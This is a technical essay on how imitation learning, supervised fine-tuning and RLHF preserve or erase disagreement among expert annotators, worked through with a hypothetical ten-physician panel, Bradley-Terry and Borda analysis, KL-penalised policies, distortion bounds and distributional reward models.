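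Flow policies turn random noise into an action in small steps. In training, the developer takes a recorded dose a and a random number z and picks a point between them. Given that point and how far along it lies, the network learns to predict the direction from z to a. To choose a dose, the policy starts from a new random number and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction. Diffusion policies work similarly, by removing noise from an action in stages.

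A flow policy still trains with squared error, so each direction it predicts is an average over only the recorded doses that could lie ahead of the current point. At the start, those doses include both 10 mg and 40 mg. Later, a point close to 40 will almost always have come from a 40 mg demonstration, so the remaining steps lead to 40 mg. Different starting numbers therefore end at different doses.

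### Limits of these policies, and how often they matter

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) analyses how these methods can still lose modes. A latent-variable policy has no demonstration to encode once it is in use, so it draws its code from a preset distribution. Developers therefore add a penalty during training that keeps the encoder's output close to that distribution. If the penalty is too strong, the encoder produces nearly the same code for every demonstration, and the code no longer identifies the strategy.

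To distinguish two equally common modes without error, the code must carry one bit of information about the action. For sixteen equally common modes, it must carry four bits. Datres and colleagues prove that the amount of information the code can carry is at most a constant divided by the strength of the penalty. ACT, a popular method for training robots, uses a default strength of 10, which they conclude is likely to leave the policy with a single mode.

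Flow and diffusion policies turn starting numbers into actions through a continuous function, so if one number leads to 10 mg and another to 40 mg, some number between them leads to 25 mg. The policy can make intermediate doses rare only if its output changes very sharply from one dose to the other. The smoother the function, the fewer well-separated modes can each receive a substantial probability. In four simulated navigation tasks, the two flow policies with the sharpest transitions succeeded at least 99% of the time. The two with smoother transitions succeeded 47% and 41% of the time, although their tasks also had sixteen routes to learn instead of two or four.

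*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) found that the ability to represent several modes does not explain the success of flow and diffusion policies in robotics, though researchers have often credited it. The paper compared flow policies with regression, which outputs a single action and trains with squared error, on 28 common benchmarks. When both used the same network designs, regression did about as well on most tasks and fell clearly behind only on a few that needed high precision. The paper also tested replacing the flow policy's random draw with the average of 64 draws. If the policy had learned two distinct strategies, the average should have failed badly, but success fell only from 97% to 95% on one task and from 80% to 76% on another.

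Regression seems to have been competitive on five standard simulated benchmarks because their demonstrations rarely showed more than one way to act. Datres and colleagues estimated that these demonstrations contained between 1.0 and 1.2 modes in a typical situation. They then recorded demonstrations on a surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways, and estimated 2.3 modes. Regression averaged the two grasps and failed every time.

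Another policy in the same experiment lost one of the two ways of grasping and still succeeded 85% of the time, so success rate is a poor test of whether a policy preserves the experts' disagreement. The benchmark results are also weak evidence about medicine or law, because nobody chose the robot tasks for how much experts disagree about them.

### From doses to words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives every possible next token its own probability. It can put half its probability on "10" and half on "40" without ever writing "25". Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the expert wrote.

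The hypothetical panel of ten physicians gave six demonstrations of immediate referral (R) and four of testing first (T). If a model recommends R with probability q, its average loss on that choice is:

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when q, the model's probability of recommending R, is 0.6. A perfectly fitted model would therefore recommend R in 60% of its answers and T in 40%, as the panel did. Cross-entropy differs from forward KL only by a constant, and it does no damage here because a language model is flexible enough to match both groups.

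The split can still disappear when the model is in use. Developers set a temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, R stays at 60%. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 for R and 0.16 for T, so R appears 0.36 / 0.52, or about 69%, of the time. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so users see only R, even though the model still gives the four physicians' view a 40% probability.

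These figures assume that each strategy starts with a single distinctive token. A low temperature favours the most common wording, which may not express the most common opinion. If the physicians who prefer R begin in three equally common ways and those who prefer T all begin the same way, each opening for R has a probability of 20% and the opening for T has 40%. Greedy decoding would then always give T, the minority's answer, and a temperature of 0.5 would give T about 57% of the time.

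Choosing one token at a time could also mix strategies. Suppose half of the experts write "10 mg twice a day" and half write "40 mg once a day". A model that chose the dose and the frequency independently would write "40 mg twice a day" in a quarter of its answers. That is 80 mg a day, while the experts' totals are 20 mg and 40 mg. Language models largely avoid this because each token's probability depends on all the earlier ones. The model learns to follow "40 mg" with "once a day" because the demonstrations always do. The first word that differs between the two groups therefore determines which strategy the model follows, as the latent variable does in a robot policy.

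The model can still produce hybrids when it has seen too few demonstrations to learn which details belong together. For example, it may have seen the 40 mg dose mostly in answers about one kind of patient and the twice-daily schedule mostly in answers about another, and combine the two for a third kind. Random sampling can also produce a word that no expert would have written at that point. The model then continues a text unlike any of its demonstrations, and may finish it as a different expert would.

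### Why fine-tuned models give less varied answers

Cross-entropy should therefore preserve disagreement in the data. Yet models' answers usually become much more alike after supervised fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. Each copy wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, and the researchers calculated how much the answers differed in meaning.

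One line of Olmo models learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by just two other AI models. This fine-tuning removed 62% of the variety in its answers, and 78% on a set of conversations about contested topics. A second line continued from that narrowed model with answers from a broader range of sources and regained some variety, ending the stage 38% below the original. Much of this is consistent with cross-entropy working as intended, because a model that imitates two similar teachers will come to resemble them. But the two lines' data also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of sources. After later stages, including preference training and reinforcement learning, both lines kept a little over a third of the original variety.

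Some of this lost variety consisted of wrong answers. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among the correct ones. Narrowing among correct answers made up less than 10% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. This separation is impossible for a contested diagnosis or legal strategy, where it is unclear which answers are wrong. Their measure also cannot show which viewpoints have disappeared. A model could lose a lot of variety in phrasing and still express both professional opinions, or keep the varied phrasing and lose one of the opinions.

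In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) attribute the loss of variety to two other effects. A model fine-tuned on a small dataset learns the dominant patterns but little from the rare ones, and it loses some of what it learned in its original training. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a model's answers to the same prompt share. For Mistral-12B on short prompts, standard fine-tuning raised the score from 12.7 to 44.5, so the answers became much more alike. The score rose for all six models on both writing tasks, except for Qwen-3-8B on short stories.

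They also tried changing the loss. Focal loss gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well, so rare patterns count for more. Another method, GEM, makes the model less prone to overconfidence, which protects more of its earlier knowledge. Combining the two, which they call TOFU, lowered Mistral's score to 21.2. An AI grader rated the quality of the model's answers 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.2 after standard fine-tuning. Variety alone would be a misleading target, since another method reached a score of 2.9 but a quality rating of only 2.0.

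*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) adds variety more selectively. In a calculation such as 5 × 3, only one number can come next, but several words might begin the explanation. The method pushes the probability of the recorded token towards one half only where the model's two or three most likely tokens leave a good deal of probability for others. On competition mathematics, this reduced Self-BLEU from 43.1 to 35.6. After reinforcement learning, the model was also about two percentage points more accurate across eight benchmarks than one that had started with standard fine-tuning.

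None of these losses is designed to reproduce the experts' proportions. For the panel's 60/40 split, focal loss with the common exponent of 2 is lowest when the model recommends R about 54% of the time. SED-SFT pulls uncertain choices towards an even split whether the experts were divided 60/40 or 95/5. These methods may stop a minority view from vanishing, but a developer could not tell the size of the minority from the resulting probabilities.

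Choosing more varied demonstrations is a more direct remedy. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, selected two equally large sets from the same pool of verified solutions, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and one with similar ones. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each set, then trained both copies with the same reinforcement learning. With eight attempts per problem, the model trained on varied solutions had a solve rate 16.9 percentage points higher on puzzle types absent from its fine-tuning. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, compared with 53 that only the other model solved.

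This is good evidence that variety in demonstrations can be useful and doesn't have to require more data. But every solution in the pool was correct, and the benefit was finding the one right answer more often, so the result doesn't show whether a similar selection would preserve two incompatible medical opinions. Karouzos and colleagues recommend drawing on more sources, but think this may only delay the narrowing unless developers also change the training objective.

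### One demonstration per case

Many datasets have only one demonstration for each prompt, so they never show two experts answering the same question. The model has to infer any disagreement from similar cases. Suppose physicians referred 60 of 100 nearly identical patients at once and tested the other 40 first. The model may learn this 60/40 split, but the split could come from disagreement between physicians, from each physician wavering from day to day, or from a difference between the patients that the notes left out.

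A demonstration also leaves out the options an expert considered and rejected, unless the expert wrote them down. Hospital records may not even contain the choice. The ECMO records do not show when clinicians intervened, so the researchers had to infer an action whenever a setting changed by more than a threshold that physicians had chosen. Such data cannot show that a clinician considered a change and decided against it.

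*RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that an expert's solution shows only one of several valid paths. Before training on a mathematics or programming problem, the model attempts it several times. If it often succeeds, the method gives the expert's solution less weight and adds the model's own correct solutions to the training data. One small model trained this way averaged 27.7% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 25.0% for the best rival method. The method needs a program that can check the answers. Without one, a developer could not tell whether the model had found a second defensible opinion or made a mistake.

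*Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty clearly. The study used the records of 950 patients, each with the one treatment plan an oncologist had documented. The model learned by reinforcement learning instead of direct imitation, but its reward still used the documented plan as the reference. An AI grader gave the highest mark for choosing the same treatment and could give substantial credit for a clinically equivalent one.

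Four oncologists then worked through 34 of the cases in the same system. They averaged 2.9 out of 5 for their choice of treatment, while the best trained model averaged 3.4. The oncologists may have done worse because they had only five rounds to request information. But they may also have preferred reasonable treatments that differed from the recorded one, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, the model's higher score shows that it is better at predicting what this hospital's oncologists did, not that it chooses better treatments.

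Even when the experts agree, the objective of imitation contains no term for the benefit to the patient, as *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) points out. If a medical community prescribes statins based on cholesterol alone, a perfect imitator will do so too. *Machine learning prediction of physician-assigned treatment categories* predicts whether heart patients will receive drugs, a procedure to open their arteries or surgery. It warns that such a model may learn local habits, referral patterns and available resources as well as medical reasons.

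### Telling the model whose judgment it is imitating

Telling the model who made each decision is one way to keep such habits apart. If the training data for the panel included each physician's name, a model could learn to recommend R for six of them and T for the other four. Without the names, the data would contain only a 60/40 mix of R and T.

Experts' names may carry useful information. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* compares patients with minor injuries who came to the same emergency department at about the same time but saw different physicians. Chance largely determined which physician each patient saw, so differences in care are unlikely to come from differences between the patients. The physician's identity explained part of the variation in how much care patients received.

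Because several experts may follow the same approach, *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) models each distinct way of acting as a "persona" that teachers can share, instead of relying on names alone. One part of its model estimates which teacher is likely to respond in a given situation, another maps that teacher to a persona, and a third chooses an action to suit the persona. The method also allows for inconsistency within one teacher as well as differences between teachers. *The Medkit-Learn(ing) Environment* (2021) lets researchers test such methods on simulated medical decisions. They can mix artificial clinicians in known proportions, some more consistent than others, and check whether a method recovers them.

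Clinical systems have made less use of this idea. Sun, Leong and Li (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports*, adapt the summary of a scan to the individual radiologist's style, but this does not ensure that the summary matches the radiologist's diagnosis. *Machine learning-based prediction of low-value care for hospitalized patients* predicts when clinicians will order albumin, a blood protein given by infusion. It does not use the individual clinician's past habits, but lists them as a future addition.

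Chen and colleagues suspect that their colon cancer records combine several styles of practice, with some oncologists gathering more evidence before deciding or accepting more side effects for a stronger treatment. In a preliminary check, their trained model showed no detectable difference between groups of patients associated with different physicians. This does not show that the oncologists practised alike, because each treated different patients, just as the judges in TRAC's comparison sentenced different defendants.

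Even with reliable labels, the developer would still have to decide how the model selects a physician or school to imitate, because a new patient's question doesn't name one. The developer can fix one, let the user choose, or have the model pick one at random in proportion to how often each appears in the training data. Some patients would get different advice depending on which option the developer chose.

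## What pairwise labels keep and what majority and averaging remove

Unlike most demonstrations, a pairwise label records the answer the expert rejected, so it can show that a physician considered waiting but preferred a test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on such labels, the experts' disagreement can shrink or vanish when the developer merges the votes, fits the reward model or trains the policy.

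### What one comparison records

Pairwise comparison cancels out differences in strictness because a strict expert is strict with both answers. Much of the leniency gap between the three psychiatrists would therefore disappear if they compared answers instead of scoring them. But a strict expert may be right that neither answer is good enough, and they cannot record that judgment by choosing between the two.

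A pattern difference survives in pairwise labels because it can change which answer wins. Psychiatrist C gave low marks to answers that did not remind users they were talking to an AI. If only one answer in a pair contained the reminder, C would tend to favour it and A might not, so their labels could differ. If neither answer contained it, C's rule would not affect the choice.

### How often professionals agree on a comparison

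*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, shows how much experts disagree even when they compare answers carefully. Its 220 published tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals in each occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by human experts and AI models. A comparison took over an hour on average. Two professionals who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time.

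The appendix explains how Patwardhan and colleagues calculated this figure. Each grader's verdict counted as 1 if the AI's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, so a win and a tie counted as half an agreement. They averaged this over all pairs of graders for each piece of work, then over all the work, leaving out 12 tasks that their automatic grader could not handle reliably. The exact result was 70.8%.

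An average agreement of 70.8% is lower than it may sound, because three graders who split two to one still score 33%, since one of the three possible pairs agrees. If every piece of work had three graders and none of them called a tie, a 70.8% average would mean that the graders were unanimous on about 56% of the work and split on the other 44%.

The figure also includes agreement by chance. GPT-4o, one of the weaker models in that 2025 test, beat the human's work only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who independently picked GPT-4o at that rate would agree on 78% of its work. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest models and attribute it to the clearer difference in quality. They considered chance-corrected statistics such as kappa less suitable for verdicts that include ties, although weighted kappa and the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha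 can handle ties.

In a follow-up, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate how bad work by GPT-5 was when that work had already lost to a human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the rater thought the AI's work was better. Pairwise labels would record all of these as the same loss.

### From ten votes to one label

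If all ten physicians on the hypothetical panel compare every pair of answers, immediate referral (R) beats both testing first (T) and waiting (W) by six to four, and T beats W by ten to zero.

A developer can keep all thirty votes or replace each set of ten with the majority's choice. The majority labels are R over T, R over W and T over W, and the six-to-four splits now look exactly like the unanimous result. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent systems use majority labels and treat the discarded split as noise.

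Asking only one physician about each pair is cheaper. If the developer picks one of the ten at random each time, T will always beat W. R has a 36% chance of beating both of the others, and T has a 40% chance. In the remaining 24% of cases, R beats T, T beats W and W beats R. No physician holds this circular view. It comes from combining labels from physicians with different rankings, but without their names, nobody could distinguish these labels from those of one confused physician.

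### The Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models usually learn from these labels through the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and predicts how often experts will prefer one answer to another from the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

The two replies to the tenant scored 1.7 and 0.4, a gap of 1.3, so the model predicts that 79% of comparisons will favour the first. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

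The loss is cross-entropy, as in supervised fine-tuning, applied here to the winner of each comparison. With only R and T, and all ten votes kept, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that R wins is 0.6. The gap r(R) − r(T) is then ln (0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so the exact split can be recovered from the gap. If the developer had used the majority label, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, whether the vote was six to four or ten to none. In practice, the gap stops growing when training ends or when a penalty on large scores outweighs the reduction in loss.

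The gap could arise because the physicians disagree with one another or because each wavers between R and T. The Bradley-Terry model represents every comparison as coming from the same somewhat inconsistent judge, so the loss treats legitimate disagreement as occasion noise. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this judge a "mythical" user, whose preferences best explain everyone's votes but may belong to nobody.

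### Why the reward model prefers testing first

With three answers, the scores can no longer match the votes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when labels depend on "hidden context", Bradley-Terry learning ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average win rate against the others. Hidden context is anything, such as the expert's identity, that influences the expert's choice but is not an input to the reward model.

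| | Against R | Against T | Against W | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| T | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| W | 0.4 | 0.0 | | 0.2 |

T has the highest average, so the reward model scores it highest, even though six of the ten physicians rank R first.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, because otherwise changing that answer's score would reduce the loss. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the average actual win rates.

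Only the averages have to match, and the individual predictions can be badly wrong. For the panel, the best-fitting scores put T 0.31 above R, and R 1.24 above W:

| Comparison | Physicians who agree | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| R beats T | 60% | 42% |
| R beats W | 60% | 78% |
| T beats W | 100% | 82% |

The reward model therefore gets the majority wrong on R and T and predicts some disagreement about T and W, where there is none. More votes would not help, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

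The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often and each answer has its own score. The ranking depends especially on how often each answer appears. If the comparisons include only R and T, R gets the higher score. No physician ranks waiting first, but if the developer draws both answers in each comparison from the model's own output, T overtakes R once more than a fifth of that output recommends waiting. Several paraphrases of the same advice can have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified loss that gives less weight to near-duplicates, but the developer must then decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

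Majority labels would restore R to first place. They make the reward model follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. R beats two, T beats one and W beats none. So the model learns to recommend referral if it is trained on majority labels, and a test if it is trained on all the votes.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend the usual practice of collecting one label per pair. They prove that under this practice the reward model gives the highest score to any answer that beats every other in the recorded labels, and suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well. But the guarantee applies to the recorded labels, not to the opinions of the whole panel. With one randomly chosen physician per pair, T is the recorded winner 40% of the time and R only 36%. A reward model also learns from many similar cases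 at once. If 60 of 100 single labels for nearly identical patients favour R over T, the model is effectively trained on a 60/40 split, and the Borda result becomes relevant again.

### When a compromise is welcome

T is a reasonable compromise in the sense that all ten physicians rank it first or second, while four rank R last. Halpern and colleagues write that Borda favours broadly acceptable answers over those with strong support from a narrower majority, and ranks polarising answers lower. They also report the classic criticism that Borda rewards bland answers. A cautious reply that nobody minds can beat a distinctive one that many experts think is clearly best.

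Whether T is a good compromise depends on how strongly the physicians feel, which the labels do not record. Suppose the four who prefer T would rate it 10, W 5 and R 0. If the other six rate R 10, T 9 and W 0, the panel's average is 9.4 for T and 6 for R. If the six instead think the delay for a test is dangerous and rate T only 1, T's average falls to 4.6, below R's. The physicians would cast the same thirty votes in either case. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average ratings from comparisons alone, however many there are.

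Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented chatbot that advises students about university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score those answers higher, although the information matters a great deal to the students who need it. The researchers add that giving extra weight to strong feelings can also be harmful, since it would favour people with extreme views.

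Borda can also miss a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which one option has the highest total benefit but isn't the best for any single query. Borda picks another option because rankings don't record how close the compromise came to being the best for each query.

Bradley-Terry learning does better when the variation is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context shifts every answer's value by random amounts drawn from the same distribution, the reward model will usually rank the answers by their true averages. This condition would hold for tired physicians who misjudge all answers to a similar degree, but not for two schools of medicine that favour different answers.

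Borda also gives experts a reason to misreport their preferences. If three of the six physicians who favour R falsely say that waiting is better than testing, T's win rate against W drops from 1.0 to 0.7 and its average to 0.55, so R wins with 0.6. The false votes would also create an apparent disagreement about T and W, on which the panel is unanimous. The three would need a good idea of how their colleagues will vote and how the developer will use the labels, and none of the studies discussed here shows that expert annotators vote this way. Majority labels would remove the incentive for this panel, since R already wins. But by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-random voting rule with at least three possible winners is open to such tactics in some situations, unless one voter decides everything.

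### From scores to a policy

The trained policy comes from a second optimisation, which can remove disagreement that the scores preserved. If the policy simply maximised its score, it would always give the top answer. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is a KL divergence multiplied by a number β, so the policy π maximises:

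J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here y stands for each possible answer. To find the best policy, we can write r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and combine the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln {π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing each of these terms by Z gives a set of probabilities that add up to 1, which we can call π*. Then:

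J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. The best policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

When only R and T are compared, the policy's odds of recommending R are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(ln 1.5 / β), or 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often the policy recommends R.

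| β | Reference policy recommends R 50% of the time | Reference policy recommends R 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 77% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 99% |

With an even reference and a β of 1, the policy reproduces the panel's split. Lowering β to 0.1 almost eliminates T, even though the reward model still has the correct gap. In the right-hand column, the reference policy has already learned the 60/40 split from demonstrations, so preference training applies the same majority a second time.

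If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, a β of 0.1 results in 95% for T and 5% for R. A user would see the model recommend testing first nearly every time and could easily conclude that physicians agree. A β of 1 results in 51% for T, 38% for R and 11% for W. This is more varied but still doesn't match the panel's opinion, since nobody ranked W first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a fully optimised policy always chooses the answer with the best average ranking, even when a majority prefers another.

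A developer can't solve this just by choosing a high β. Suppose nine of the ten physicians reject an answer because it contains a dangerous mistake, and the tenth overlooks the mistake. With an even reference and a β of 1, the policy would still give that answer 10% of the time. A β of 0.1 would practically eliminate it, but also most of the four physicians' considered view. The same β applies to both because the reward model stores oversights and legitimate disagreement in the same form.

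Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model but still has the problem. Gölz and colleagues treat it as equivalent to RLHF in their analysis because it is designed to reach the same best policy. Remedies have to change what the model learns from the labels, for example by training it on the share of experts on each side or by having it predict a spread of scores.

### What social choice theory guarantees

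Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Researchers have recently used it to ask how badly RLHF can serve a group whose members disagree. Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of a training method as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any policy could achieve to the average benefit of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average benefit they might have had.

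These bounds assume that each person follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, with benefits between 0 and 1 and a sharpness s that determines how reliably the person picks the more beneficial answer. If each person supplies only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about s/2. When s is 5, the exact bound is 2.53. Without a KL penalty, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s for large s and grows no faster than s². With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with s.

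That last result depends on an unfavourable choice of comparisons. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* with a finer analysis of RLHF that also limits extreme rewards (Haghtalab worked on both papers). They find that RLHF can be nearly as beneficial on average as the best possible policy when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the reference policy's output. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This supports collecting comparisons of the model's own recent answers, but it does not show that minority opinions survive, because a policy can have a high average benefit while ignoring a minority.

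Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion in the analysis by Gölz and colleagues. It uses no scores and looks for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy divides its probability among the answers in the cycle. But if one answer beats every other, the policy gives only that answer, unless a KL penalty prevents this. For the panel, Nash learning would recommend R every time. This restores the majority preference between R and T, which Borda reversed, but completely removes the four physicians' first choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes policies that follow the proportions of opinion in the population.

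Another option is to give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method for this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. It learns from one comparison per user and matches the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The developer must know which groups a user belongs to, so the method suits differences in taste better than a dispute between physicians, where the patient usually belongs to neither side.

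Most of these results measure how satisfied people are with the answers they receive and treat each label as a vote for the voter's own benefit, but an expert's label is a judgment about what would be good for someone else. If ten physicians split into two groups over a patient, and one group is right and the other wrong, the average benefit to the physicians matters little.

Training a reward model can reverse even a unanimous judgment. Ordinary Borda ranks T above W if everyone does, but real reward models cannot score each answer independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied reward models that score answers with a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that such a model can rank two answers in the opposite order to every annotator. Halpern and colleagues explain that this happens because a better fit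 to the other comparisons outweighs the error. The proof does not show how often this happens.

Developers could keep some of the lost information with little extra effort. With one comparison per person, an evenly divided group with strong opinions can produce the same labels as a group in which nobody cares. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions about the form of people's preferences, to work out which types of opinion exist and how common each is. The developer would need to record which labels came from the same expert.

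## Reward models that store a spread of judgments

An answer that four physicians each rate 3 out of 5 has the same average as one they rate 1, 5, 1 and 5. A reward model trained on averages therefore learns the same score for an answer that everyone finds mediocre and one that splits the physicians in half. Xu and colleagues point out that HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated chatbot answers, at first contained only averages. Its makers later released the individual ratings.

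The Bradley-Terry model has a similar weakness, since a small gap between two scores can mean either that the experts were undecided or that they disagreed with each other. Several newer designs try to distinguish the two.

### Soft labels

A soft label replaces the winner of a comparison with the share of experts on each side. Six of the ten physicians on the hypothetical panel prefer immediate referral (R) to testing first (T), so the label is 0.6 instead of 1. The reward model's cross-entropy loss is lowest when it predicts a 60% chance that R wins. Training on all ten votes separately gives the same average loss, so a soft label is mainly a compact way to store votes that a majority label throws away. The model still gives each answer only one score, so it can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware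 Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*.

The best evidence for soft labels comes from classification, where a model directly predicts the share of annotators who chose each label. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared soft and majority labels on sentence pairs with 100 annotators each, ambiguous photographs with about 50, and texts that about seven people had rated for politeness. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' shares on all three. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but its results for the separate datasets work out to 13%, 32% and 16%, an average of about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change detectably on the other two.

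Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. Their argument is convincing with 100 annotators who have corrected their slips, but less so with a handful. Three physicians drawn at random from the panel could never produce a soft label of 0.6. They would be unanimous one time in five, and one time in three most of them would favour T, the choice of the panel's minority.

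### Distributions of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, changes the output instead. The reward model reads a question and one answer, and predicts the range of scores that different people might give. In the mean-and-variance version, it outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve. When answer a beats answer b, the loss is:

−ln Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)]

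Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The categorical version outputs a probability for each of several fixed scores, such as 1 to 5. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a score drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b, with a tie counting as half a win.

A model can learn the spread of experts' scores from data that contain only winners, because the spread affects how an answer's win rate changes with its opponent. Suppose answer A gets 1 from half the experts and 5 from the rest, while answer B gets 3 from everyone. Against another answer that everyone scores 3, both have a win rate of one half. Against an answer that everyone scores 4, A still wins half the time but B never wins. Comparisons of only one pair of answers therefore give no information about the spread.

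Both versions treat the two scores in a comparison as independent, although the same person judges both answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, let the scores correlate during training, more strongly when more annotators called the pair a tie. They also use the strength of each preference, counting a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The loss is the KL divergence between the shares of annotators who chose each label and the shares the model predicts.

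### The missing scale

In the mean-and-variance version, the chance that a beats b depends only on the gap between the means divided by the combined spread. If the means are 6 and 5 and both standard deviations are 1, a wins 76% of the time. The same is true if the means are 12 and 10 and both standard deviations are 2. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number never changes a prediction, so the true scale can't be determined from any number of comparisons, which statisticians call an identification problem.

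The problem is worse when developers compare only answers to the same question, as they usually do, because the multiplier can then differ between questions. A model could predict a wide spread for the tenant's question about rent and a narrow one for a patient's question about a symptom, even if experts disagreed equally about both, so a rule such as "consult a human when the standard deviation exceeds 2" would be meaningless. Doubling the scale would not change which answer to a question has the best combination of mean and spread, but it would double the gaps between scores, which has the same effect as halving β in training with a KL penalty.

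The fixed thresholds that Zhang and colleagues use do set a scale, since doubling all the numbers would make the model predict fewer ties. Fang and colleagues solve the problem for data that records only winners. They add two labels, called anchors, to individual answers: whether the answer's quality is above a low threshold τ₁, and whether it is above a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing each threshold, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve with those probabilities below them, then:

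σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Two thresholds are enough to find the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 3. If the chance of passing the first were 98% instead, z₁ would be about 2, so the mean would still be 7 but the standard deviation would be about 1.5.

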